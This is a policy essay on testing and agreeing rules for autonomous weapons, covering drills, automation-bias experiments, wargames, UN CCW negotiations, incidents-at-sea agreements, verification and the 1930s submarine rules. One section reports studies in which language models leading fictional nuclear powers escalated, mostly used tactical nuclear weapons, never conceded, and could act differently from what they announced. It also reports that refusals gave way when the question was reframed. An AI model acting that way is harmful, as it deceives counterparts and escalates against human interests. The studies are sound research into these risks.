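Martins (1994), in *Rules of Engagement for Land Forces*, a US Army lawyer's study, describes two failures. In October 1983, Marines guarding a compound at Beirut airport carried a card that told them to keep a loaded magazine in their rifles while on post. Their commander had separately ordered sentries at interior posts to keep magazines out, to prevent accidental shots. When a truck drove at the compound, the sentries had to load before they could fire. One loaded but didn't shoot, and the truck bomb killed 241 people. (Martins adds that better rules would not have prevented the disaster, since the bomb would probably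 have caused heavy casualties even from the road outside.)

In Somalia in 1993, a soldier killed an unarmed civilian who was running away, and later said he had fired a warning shot, as his rules of engagement allowed. The court-martial that sentenced him for negligent homicide also found that the rules "were not clearly stated to the soldiers".

Martins thinks armies treat ROE too much like legislation for soldiers to interpret, when people under fire fall back on what they have practised. He proposes four standing rules, abbreviated RAMP, for soldiers to rehearse until they follow them automatically: return fire with aimed fire, anticipate attack, measure the force used, and protect with deadly force only human life and designated property. An autonomous weapon needs longer rules, which staff can study before launch, but an operator with seconds to stop an attack needs rules about as short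 as RAMP.

### How forces rehearse rules now

The simplest method is the short scenario. *Rules of Engagement Dilemma Training*, a US Army list of such scenarios, includes a large crowd approaching with unknown intentions and someone throwing rocks from an unknown location. Decision games add a mission and a set of written rules. In the Marine Corps Association's *Kill All the Lawyers*, players lead a platoon protecting an embassy. A military lawyer has told them that one faction is hostile. He has also told them that they may use "proportional force" in defence, may not use tear gas and must minimise collateral damage. The players must decide what "proportional" means once shooting starts.

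In command-post exercises, a headquarters staff runs an operation without most of the troops. The Strategy Bridge's *Train Like You Fight and the Command Post Exercise* criticizes these exercises for often being scripted, and compares them to a platoon attacking a pop-up target on a timer. Scripted exercises are a poor test of rules for an autonomous weapon because the enemy won't adapt to those rules, for example by noticing that the munitions avoid towns and moving its radars into one.

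Wargames have an opponent who reacts, and they can show that a rule doesn't fit a new weapon. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that after a wargame with the Hoover Institution, CNAS judged that existing rules for avoiding collisions at sea and in the air were inadequate or ambiguous for uncrewed craft.

An equivalent for autonomous weapons would give several teams the same rules and the same situations, and measure four things:

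- *Correct decisions*: how often a team approves an attack it should refuse, and how often it refuses one it should approve.
- *Time taken*: whether the answer comes while it can still change what the weapon does.
- *Limits overridden*: how often a team breaks a limit or asks for an exception, and whether it does so more when it is losing.
- *Disagreement*: how often two commanders reading the same rule decide differently.

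The first measure needs an answer key, which lawyers and commanders from outside the unit could write before the exercise. If they can't agree on an answer, the rule needs redrafting before any team sees it.

### Do people trust machines too much or too little?

The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice when it is right.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest military-themed experiment, described in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy from features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds, each person did ten trials, with 7 or 10 seconds in each to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most trials, an AI or a human analyst then offered an identification, which was right or wrong at random, and the person could change their answer.

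People switched their answers in 23% of the trials with advice. Since random advice contradicts a first answer only about half the time, they may have switched in close to half of the disagreements. Willingness to switch after AI advice rose from 20% to 25% as people's knowledge and experience of AI increased, then fell to 16% among those with the most. A little familiarity with AI may therefore be worse than none for an operator. But some of the advice was correct, so switching was not always an error.

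Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found much stronger effects in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants saw eight images marked with enemy or civilian symbols, each for about two-thirds of a second. They then tried to remember which symbol had gone with one of the images, heard a robot's opinion, and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot warned them that it could be wrong, and it agreed or disagreed with them at random.

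When an AI disagreed with their identification of a target as enemy or civilian, 135 people in a laboratory reversed their answer 58% of the time, and 423 people online did so 67% of the time. In those trials, accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the laboratory and from 65% to 41% online. Participants were more willing to change "enemy" to "civilian" than the reverse, which suggests that they took the task seriously. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military procedures.

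Soldiers may be less likely than civilians to follow wrong AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) used the aircraft task to compare 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier trials, where people could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. When only trials in which the AI was wrong were counted, the rates were about 8% and 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill. Cadets also switched their answers nearly twice as often when told that their adviser had been extensively tested, while the public barely reacted.

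Military training may not explain the whole gap, since the cadets did the task in 2025 and the public in 2022, when AI was less familiar.

The study seems to overstate how often people distrusted correct advice. It reports that both groups rejected such advice in about 45% of trials, which would make distrust the more common mistake. But the figure covers 516 cadet trials, about as many as one would expect if the researchers had counted every easy trial with AI advice. They would then have counted it as distrust when someone kept a correct first answer that the AI agreed with.

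These experiments probably had different results largely because the cadets still had a guide to check against, while Holbrook's participants could compare the robot's opinion only with their memory. Experience with the real task seems to matter too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four studies without such evidence used experts doing tasks that matched their own work.

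Machine advisers can also influence moral judgements. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with a robot or a human adviser, then chose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in a fictional war. After advice to minimise total deaths, 30 cadets changed their answer. When the same adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again. The robot and the human were about equally persuasive. No group answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. Still, a commander weighing an attack on a radar against the risk to nearby civilians should probably see both considerations at once, as Tossell and colleagues recommend, so that the one mentioned last doesn't determine the decision.

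### What this means for the person with the stop button

An operator who sees only the munition's label, "radar", is in much the same position as Holbrook's participants. A separate picture of the target would help. Asking operators to record their own judgement before they see the label might also help, and Holbrook and colleagues suggest testing this kind of intervention.

Stopping should also take no more effort than approving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's labels and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work.

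None of the cadets' trials tested whether people notice a problem that nobody has pointed out. Missing such a problem is the most worrying failure with a human-supervised weapon, which attacks unless someone intervenes. An exercise should therefore include wrong attacks that trigger no alarm, and should record how many the operator stops.

More accurate weapons may make operators harder to test. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If the munition is wrong once in 1,000 attacks, an operator could go a whole career without seeing a mistake. Trainers would have to plant many mistakes, because an operator who catches all 30 planted in a test could still be missing up to about one in ten.

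### RAND's wargame with autonomous forces

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by the American research organisation RAND, describes a wargame about a conventional conflict between forces with AI and autonomous systems. The human players could choose how much autonomy to give their machines.

In a RAND wargame, the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. Players also changed their autonomy settings to show resolve, much as a government might move a warship. RAND concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially signals of de-escalation.

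This was a single exploratory game, so it can show that something is possible but not how likely it is. RAND recommended playing more scenarios. The finding about settings is still useful to anyone writing a protocol. If a commander switches on the unsupervised mode to look determined, the choice of setting is no longer based on the danger to civilians. The rules for the radar hunt specify where that mode is allowed, but they don't rule out using it to send a message.

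In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) adapted a commercial tabletop game, modifying its engagement statistics to include remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles in fights between companies of troops. A game like this can show how people use a weapon, but it can't measure the weapon's reliability, because the game's designers set that themselves.

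### Language models as national leaders

Other researchers have replaced the human players with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. An early study by Rivera and colleagues, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. The models it tested are now long out of date. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional US–China crisis. According to a later summary by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts.

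In the most detailed study, *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a side's action with a more violent one and told only that side it was an accident.

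Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident pushed an already extreme choice to the maximum. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* praises the design but calls it "sweeping" to claim that such games prove AI will necessarily create dangerous new paths to escalation.

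Newer work suggests that whether a model answers depends heavily on how the question is worded. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models a crisis game in which one of two countries had nuclear weapons. Several models refused to answer a direct question about launching a strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. A refusal during testing is therefore weak evidence of what a model would do if the decision were described differently. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of test to nuclear proliferation and arms control.

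All these studies test models as decision-makers in a crisis, whereas a munition that compares radar signals with a list makes no such decisions. The studies would be more relevant if a headquarters used a language model to interpret its rules or recommend strikes. That model should then go through the same exercise as the staff. Payne's deadlines and hidden accidents would also be worth copying in exercises for people.

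### Example: eight teams and one set of rules

In this fictional example, the air force tests the rules for the radar hunt on eight teams that work separately. Each team has a commander, a legal adviser and an operator.

| Case | The teams' answers | Chance that two teams disagree |
|---|---|---|
| A listed radar is transmitting beside a mobile clinic that opened in the eastern half after the last reconnaissance. The link works. | Four hold fire, three attack, one asks the division commander | 68% |
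| A munition loses its link in the eastern half, then crosses into the western half four minutes later. What will it do? | Five say it flies to the disposal area, three say it keeps hunting | 54% |
| A munition hits a decoy transmitter in an empty field. | All eight recall the rest | 0% |

The last column comes from counting pairs. Eight teams make 28 pairs, and in the clinic case 19 of them gave different answers.

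The *clinic* case exposes two gaps. The rules require operators to check the latest pictures for civilians but don't specify how close is too close. They also require everyone to cancel if civilians "enter the area", which could mean all 400 square kilometres, so one farmer on a bicycle could end the mission. The typical team took four minutes to decide, but the radar transmitted for only 90 seconds. Only two teams noticed the worst problem, which is that the ten-minute unsupervised mode was allowed in the east because nobody lived there.

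The drafters might write, "Do not approve an attack if people, an occupied building or a medical site are within 300 metres of the radar." Analysts would use the warhead's effects to set the real distance. A second new rule would switch off the unsupervised mode across the eastern half as soon as anyone finds a civilian site there. It would apply to every munition that operators can still reach. The drafters would also narrow the cancellation rule so that it covers only civilians near a possible target. That change loosens a limit, so the theatre commander would have to approve it.

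The *lost link* case is different because nobody can give the munition an order, and its software already contains one reading of the rule. If the engineers programmed it to check only where it was when the link failed, it would keep hunting over the western half for six more minutes, and five of the eight teams would have launched it with a false idea of what it could do. The drafters should change the software as well as the text, so that the munition checks its current position throughout and leaves for the disposal area before it reaches the line. The engineers would then have to repeat the lost-link tests.

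The *decoy* case shows that agreement among the teams doesn't prove a rule is good. All eight teams applied the stop condition correctly, and the enemy grounded every munition of that type with a cheap transmitter. Exempting decoys would be risky, because crews would be tempted to call every mistake a decoy. It might be better to keep the recall but have the outside investigators on standby, so that the theatre commander could lift the suspension within hours if pictures show that the munition hit a decoy and harmed nobody.

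Eight new teams should then try the revised rules on fresh cases, since the first teams would remember the discussion. If they split seven to one over a radar beside a school, the chance that two teams picked at random disagree has fallen to 25%. The organisers should still ask the eighth team what it read differently, as it may have found another gap.

### Would people behave the same way in war?

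A bad result in an exercise is more informative than a good one. If rested officers with a legal adviser can't agree on what a rule means, tired officers under attack probably won't either. But officers who apply the rule perfectly in an exercise may not do so in war, because in the exercise they know nobody will die, someone is watching, and there is probably a trick.

Organisers can make the exercise somewhat more like combat by running it at four in the morning, cutting communications, reporting lost aircraft, and slipping a few test cases into ordinary shifts without warning. Since the Patriot crews of 2003 had little practice with false alarms, many of the cases should be ones where the right answer is to wait. Repetition would also help if Martins is right that people under stress do what they have practised.

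Exercises are also limited by what their designers can imagine. The US Naval War College wargamed a conflict with Japan for years before the Second World War. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in that war, later said the games had predicted every Japanese tactic except the kamikaze, according to lecture slides from ISODARCO (2024), an Italian arms-control school. Kamikaze attacks killed thousands of sailors. An opposing team would be more likely to find tactics the designers missed if it had read the munitions' rules. A real enemy could work out many of those rules by noting which radars survive.

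## Can rival states agree on rules in advance?

The rules for the radar hunt bind only the air force that wrote them. Its enemy may launch munitions with no boundary, timer or list of permitted targets. A government that wants to limit the weapons its forces will face has to persuade its rivals to accept those limits, preferably before a war.

### Why a rival might accept, or refuse

Suppose two hostile navies patrol a strait with armed uncrewed boats that can fire without approval, and a boat from one navy meets a boat from the other 50 times a day. At each meeting, each boat has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misclassifying a harmless manoeuvre as an attack and opening fire. The navies should then expect a mistaken attack about once every 100 days. If one navy forbids its boats to fire first, they should still expect one about every 200 days, because the other navy's boats can still fire by mistake.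 The first navy can remove the remaining risk only if its rival accepts the same rule.

Shared limits could also reduce the pressure to strike first. If a navy expects its rival's boats to attack within seconds, it has a reason to set its own boats to fire sooner, which gives the rival the same reason. Such speed led to unintended escalation in RAND's wargame. If each navy believed that the other's boats needed a person's approval to attack, both could wait before firing.

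The same limit rarely disadvantages both sides equally. If two states agree that a weapon must return to base when it loses its communication link, the one with better jammers gains. A state short of soldiers may want autonomous weapons more than a populous neighbour does. Some governments also see these weapons as an improvement. Russia said in September 2026 that autonomous weapons had big advantages and that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

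The other reason to refuse is that a rival could cheat. A drone that hunts for ten minutes may differ from one that hunts for ten hours only by a number in its software, which satellites cannot detect. A state that suspects its rival of removing a limit will want to remove its own. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, add that AI changes so quickly that it may have moved on before negotiators finish.

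### The rolling text

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on a draft called the rolling text, which the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised as the talks went on. The group's task was to agree on "elements of an instrument" without settling whether the instrument would be legally binding.

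The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), takes its name from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems. It covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, even if a person set the target parameters beforehand. It would prohibit:

- using a weapon that is inherently indiscriminate, causes unnecessary suffering or is otherwise incapable of lawful use
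- using a weapon if its effects in an attack can't be anticipated and limited as the law requires
- attacking civilians or civilian objects.

These mostly restate existing law. The second matters most for preset rules because it would prohibit sending a drone to roam a city for a week.

The draft goes further in calling for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It lists measures that states "should" take to provide this:

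- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters, for example by learning during the mission
- make sure that people can switch it off in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself
- keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

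The rules for the radar hunt would probably comply with all of this, but much looser rules might too, because the draft sets no numerical limits. A state that let a swarm search 5,000 square kilometres for two days could say that it had limited the area and the duration.

The phrase "context-appropriate" did not specify when people have to exercise control. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair asked delegations whether someone must oversee the weapon while it selects and attacks a target, or whether control can sometimes come earlier. If someone always had to oversee the weapon at that stage, the radar hunt's ten-minute unsupervised mode would be unacceptable, however carefully people planned it.

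### What the experts cut

*Working paper* (2025), by Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland, records that in November 2025, 42 parties called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. The draft then lost several of its stricter provisions.

By July 2026, the draft no longer limited targets to military objects. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked states to restore this rule as a limit to objects that are military by nature, and to add its proposed ban on targeting people. It still considered the July draft strong enough to start negotiations. It particularly wanted to keep the rule about anticipating and limiting effects, and the requirements for predictability and reliability.

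On 3 September, the second-to-last day of the meeting, the chair removed a paragraph telling states not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that they could not use lawfully. He explained that some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already had (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion.

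The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening it. The final version no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Brazil complained that it also failed to recognise the existing prohibition on weapons whose effects can't be anticipated or limited. If Brazil is right, the report lost two of the provisions the ICRC had most wanted to keep.

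The loss of the words "predictability" and "reliability" is particularly unfortunate. Testers can measure whether a weapon attacks the wrong vehicle or crosses its boundary, so these words could have given later negotiators a basis for numerical limits.

It is less clear whether the final report kept the explicit limits on targets, duration, area and number of attacks. The chair said the report specified how people exercise control, and Brazil found a "baseline of measures" in it. But Panama regretted the lack of guidance on applying control in practice, and France listed limits on a weapon changing its own mission parameters among the missing elements.

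The main phrase also seems to have changed. American, Brazilian and Turkish delegates all spoke of "control and human judgment", where "human" may describe only the judgment. Italy said that control could be direct or indirect, which favours rules set before launch because planning is the most obvious kind of indirect control.

The experts did agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon, which had been one of their main disagreements. In a United Nations transcript from 4 September, the chair explained that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. A Patriot battery would therefore seem to count even when its crew approves every shot. The definition excludes weapons sent against a specific group of targets, such as a formation the attackers have identified themselves, but not weapons sent against a general category of target. This is close to the American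 directive's distinction between a tank formation and a model of tank, and it has the same difficulty when the formation scatters.

Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations and did not require constant direct human control.

### The November conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the report. The main advocates of a binding treaty were three European states (Austria, Belgium and Ireland) along with Brazil, Mexico, Panama and New Zealand. They wanted states to negotiate it within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting. Before the conference, Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026) reported that a coalition of 50 states, led by Ireland, had proposed 25 days of negotiations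 in 2027.

Russia argued that existing law covers autonomous weapons and that each state should decide how to exercise control. It objected to the agenda on the first day, blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union. Delegates had to continue informally, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. In September it had praised the experts' report but wanted more time to clarify how existing law applies and when states should review modified weapons. It also suggested that states voluntarily share information about their practice. Clarifying the law and sharing information are useful, but neither requires postponing a decision on binding rules for five years.

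China's position was less clear. In September it supported "continuous development of rules" within the CCW and a mandate that everyone could accept. That commits it to very little, as did its narrow 2022 proposal for a ban.

The ICRC had asked for binding rules within a year. Afterwards it said it regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

On 21 November, the conference gave the expert group two more years to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus, with a report due in 2028. Jurist reports that states will wait until the drafting is finished to decide whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Stanciuc writes that the treaty's supporters softened their position in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

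The Swiss hosts called this a "significant step forward", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots thought the mandate had been diluted. The hosts have a point, because the experts may now draft an instrument, whereas before they could only list its elements. But any state can still block the text in 2028 or prevent it from being legally binding, and by then armies will have had two more years to field new weapons.

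Supporters could leave the CCW and write a treaty without the states that object, as others did with anti-personnel mines in 1997. Jurist reports that Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument or open to negotiating one, so the treaty would have plenty of participants. Singapore objected in September that a treaty would hardly be effective without the states that have significant capabilities in these weapons. Such a treaty could still affect how those states fight alongside allies, much as Britain's membership of the cluster munitions convention complicates joint operations with the United States, but it would not govern what a Russian or American weapon does when it loses its communications link over a city.

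### Promises without a treaty

Looser agreements are quicker because states can join without waiting for everyone else. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and more than 50 states endorsed it over the next two years. They promise, among other things, to conduct legal reviews of weapons, involve senior officials in high-consequence uses, test systems throughout their life cycles, and keep the ability to switch off any system that behaves in unintended ways.

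These commitments are sensible and resemble the Pentagon's own requirements, but they include no penalties, inspectors or figures for acceptable error. Neither Russia nor China endorsed the declaration, so it mostly helps friendly states adopt similar practices. It doesn't restrain an enemy, but it has some value for coalition partners, who need to know how each other's weapons behave.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM, have gone further but seem to be losing support. At the first, in The Hague in 2023, about 60 states backed a general call to action, including the United States and China. About as many backed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in 2024, this time without China. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the closing declaration, and neither the United States nor China did. The declaration covered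 matters such as human responsibility, clear chains of command and robust testing. It was not binding, so the prospect of legal obligation can't be the only obstacle to agreement among major powers.

Rival states may be more likely to accept narrower agreements. Fujimoto and Benz distinguish arms control, which limits or reduces weapons, from confidence-building measures, which lower the danger through transparency and cooperation. A navy could accept confidence-building measures without giving up any of its boats.

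### When two uncrewed craft meet

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships shadowed each other so closely that some collided. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the two navies promised to keep clear of each other, signal their intentions and stop simulated attacks, such as aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. They also agreed to exchange information after incidents and meet regularly to discuss them, and neither side had to give up any ships.

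In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "autonomous incidents agreement" modeled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. Uncrewed craft need a separate agreement because the old rules assume that each ship has a captain who can interpret signals and use common sense. CNAS's wargame also suggested that the old rules don't suit uncrewed craft.

The details remain open, but for the two navies in the strait the agreement might work like this:

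1. *Identify*. When the boats are five nautical miles apart, each broadcasts that it is uncrewed and whether an operator is in contact with it. At 30 knots each, they would meet in five minutes, which gives the operators time to talk over an agreed channel.
2. *Keep clear*. If they are heading straight for each other, both turn right, as ordinary collision rules already require. Without a common rule, each boat's software might keep reacting to the other's turns, like two people trying to pass in a corridor.
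3. *Don't threaten*. Neither boat points a weapon at the other or tracks it with a targeting radar.
4. *Don't fire first*. If one boat comes too close, the other moves away and alerts its operator.
5. *Fail predictably*. A boat that loses its link broadcasts a warning, disarms its weapons and heads slowly for an agreed waiting area.
6. *Explain*. After a collision or a shot, the navies speak within an hour and exchange records within two days.

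The fourth rule is harder to program than it looks. If one boat's sensor registers a wave hitting the hull as gunfire, and the boat is allowed to shoot back automatically, it will fire. The other boat, which really is under attack, will then fire too. Both will have followed the rule as programmed. The agreement could prevent this by requiring an operator's approval for return fire. An uncrewed boat would sometimes be lost while waiting for approval, but in peacetime that is a much smaller loss than a battle that nobody ordered.

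The agreement would also need to cover what happens if somebody seizes or shoots at an uncrewed craft. A government may be more willing to attack a boat with nobody aboard, but its rival may also find it easier not to retaliate. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying it would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The navies could agree to respond to the loss of an uncrewed boat with a call and a claim for compensation before anyone uses force.

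An incidents agreement covers encounters between forces that are not at war. Once fighting begins, the navies will want their boats to attack, and the agreement would not protect a farmer living beneath weapons that are hunting for radars. It could still make fighting less likely to start by mistake. It also suits rivals who distrust each other, because each navy can see on its own radar whether the other's boat turned right as agreed.

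### What can states verify?

Compliance with most limits on autonomous weapons is hard to observe. Nuclear inspectors could often rely on physical measurements. For example, one treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. No equivalent measurement can reveal an AI system's harmful behaviour in advance. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside neural networks, but their methods can't yet give evidence that experts generally accept.

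Inspections work best on hardware. Inspectors could confirm that a munition has a radio for cancel orders and a self-destruct device, or that its battery can't last more than 90 minutes. Negotiators may therefore do better to limit battery life than to set limits on the timer, although a state could cheat by fitting a bigger battery later.

Inspectors can also check whether software matches an approved version without reading it. A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a program, and in practice it changes if anyone alters even one character. A state could give inspectors the hash of its approved software to compare with hashes from munitions they choose at random. If 10 of a state's 200 munitions contained forbidden software, checking 20 would find at least one about 66% of the time. Inspectors would have to check 51 for a 95% chance.

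Matching hashes would show only that the sampled munitions held the approved program on that day. Inspectors still wouldn't know what the program does, and a crew could load a different one after they leave. Inspectors would also need to trust the equipment that reads the software, since a rigged computer could report a false hash. States may resist more intrusive checks. Türkiye put on record in September that nothing in the experts' report required anyone to share source code or training data.

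*Shared test results* can show how one version of a weapon behaved under certain conditions. If the two navies ran lost-link trials together, for example, both would learn how reliably that version of the boat disarms itself. But a state could test a reliable version and field another. Recording a hash of the tested program would let inspectors check later whether the fielded boats carried it.

Rival states will probably share the results of collision-avoidance tests but keep the results of target-recognition tests secret. Two rival navies lose little by showing how their autonomous boats avoid collisions, and both gain if they can predict how the other's boats will move. But an air force that reveals which vehicles its munitions mistake for radars also shows the enemy how to make decoys. As a result, rivals will probably learn least about each other's recognition errors, which are the most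 dangerous to civilians.

Preserved attack records help establish what happened after something has gone wrong. Recordings from the Vincennes, for example, contradicted the crew's reports of a descending fighter. A similar record from an uncrewed boat could show what its sensors detected, which rule its software applied and whether an operator approved the shot.

A boat's log is more convincing if nobody could have rewritten it. Each boat could send a hash of its log to a neutral organisation every minute, and entries changed after that would no longer match the hash. A match shows that the entries haven't been altered since the hash was sent, but the software could have recorded false entries from the start. If one boat's log shows incoming fire and the other's shows no shot, investigators would need further evidence, such as damage to the hull or a third country's radar data.

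Records are also useful only if states hand them over. A navy may share its records after a peacetime incident to avoid a war, but an army at war will worry that its logs reveal tactics or evidence of a crime. The submarine rules of 1930 and 1936 provided for no inspectors, so other states had to judge compliance from what submarines did. For autonomous weapons on land, states may often have to judge compliance from craters, wreckage and witnesses. This evidence can show that a munition struck outside an agreed area or hit a clinic, but it will rarely show whether someone removed the boundary, set it incorrectly or lost control of the weapon.

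## Would the limits hold once fighting starts?

The submarine rules of the 1930s, the best-known case of rival states agreeing in peacetime on how to use a new weapon, lasted only weeks into the Second World War.

### The submarine rules

Traditionally, a warship that met an enemy merchant ship had to stop and search it, and could sink it only in special circumstances, after moving everyone aboard to safety. German submarines broke these rules in the First World War. In 1922, five naval powers drafted a treaty barring submarines from attacking merchant shipping, but France never ratified it. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 instead held submarines to the same rules as surface warships, and a Protocol of 1936 repeated this. Lifeboats counted as a safe place only if land or another vessel was close enough to protect the people in them. The main exception was for ships that refused to stop or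 resisted a search.

The rules had wide support. By 1939, 48 states had joined the Protocol, including every country that later fought in World War II except Romania, according to Robertson's *U.S. Policy on Targeting Enemy Merchant Shipping*. When submarines sank neutral merchant ships during the Spanish Civil War, several European powers agreed to counter-attack and, if possible, destroy any submarine that broke the Protocol.

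But a submarine could hardly follow the rules. It had too few sailors to board other ships and little room for prisoners, and on the surface even a single gun could seriously threaten it. HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan*, a review of Joel Holwitt's history of the American decision, describes a 1935 article by Hyman Rickover, then a US Navy lieutenant commander. Rickover noticed that the treaty protected armed merchant ships as fully as unarmed ones, and predicted that navies would therefore ignore it.

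Germany entered the war with regulations that included the London limits, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Trial of Admiral Doenitz*. The Nuremberg judgment, in the copy on the history website PHDN, records how German orders then loosened:

- *21 September 1939*: attack any ship sailing without lights at night in the English Channel.
- *17 October*: attack all enemy merchant ships without warning.
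- *1 January 1940*: attack Greek ships around the British Isles, and ships of any nationality in the Bristol Channel.
- *6 January*: attack all ships in a defined part of the North Sea.
- *18 January*: sink ships without warning near enemy coasts, wherever Germany could pretend that a mine had done it. American, Italian, Japanese and Soviet ships were exempt.

Germany had a plausible reason for the early steps. Britain was arming its merchant ships and telling them to report submarines by radio, and on 1 October it announced that it had ordered them to ram submarines if possible. But the January orders also covered neutral ships that had done none of this. Germany presumably spared the four exempt countries' ships because it didn't want to provoke their governments, so the limit lasted longest where breaking it would have harmed Germany's own interests.

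The United States abandoned the rules much faster. At 5:52 p.m. Washington time on 7 December 1941, about four and a half hours after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan. The Navy had spent a year preparing for this. A war plan of December 1940 let fleet commanders close certain areas to merchant ships and capture, but not sink, any that entered. In February, Stark told the commander of the Asiatic Fleet that he could assume Japan's military controlled all merchant shipping in those areas. By September, Stark and his chief planner had decided to drop the limits as soon as war began, without waiting to retaliate for a Japanese violation. Holwitt found no record that they discussed this with the navy secretary or President Roosevelt, although HistoryNet's reviewer doubts that Roosevelt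 was unaware.

One of the main arguments for setting limits early is that people judge more calmly before the shooting starts. This history weakens that argument, because Stark and his planners used a year of peace to plan how to break the rule.

### What Nuremberg did about it

After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal tried Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines and later its navy. It did not find him guilty for attacks on armed British merchant ships, because Britain had made those ships part of its naval intelligence network. But it found that he had violated the Protocol by ordering submarine crews to sink neutral ships without warning and not to rescue survivors. His lawyers argued that enemy aircraft had made rescue impossible. The tribunal answered that if a submarine couldn't rescue a ship's crew, it had to let the ship go.

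But the tribunal did not punish Dönitz for these breaches. PHDN's text cites a British order of May 1940 to sink all vessels at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. It also cites Admiral Chester Nimitz's statement that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war.

Lawyers disagreed about what this meant. One US Navy lawyer wrote in 1955 that the Protocol was "defunct". Robertson argued the next year that the tribunal had only reduced the sentence, and that its findings of guilt showed the rule was still law. He also pointed out that both sides had excused their attacks by calling them reprisals or by saying that armed ships in convoys were no longer "merchant" ships. They would not have needed these excuses if the rule had lapsed.

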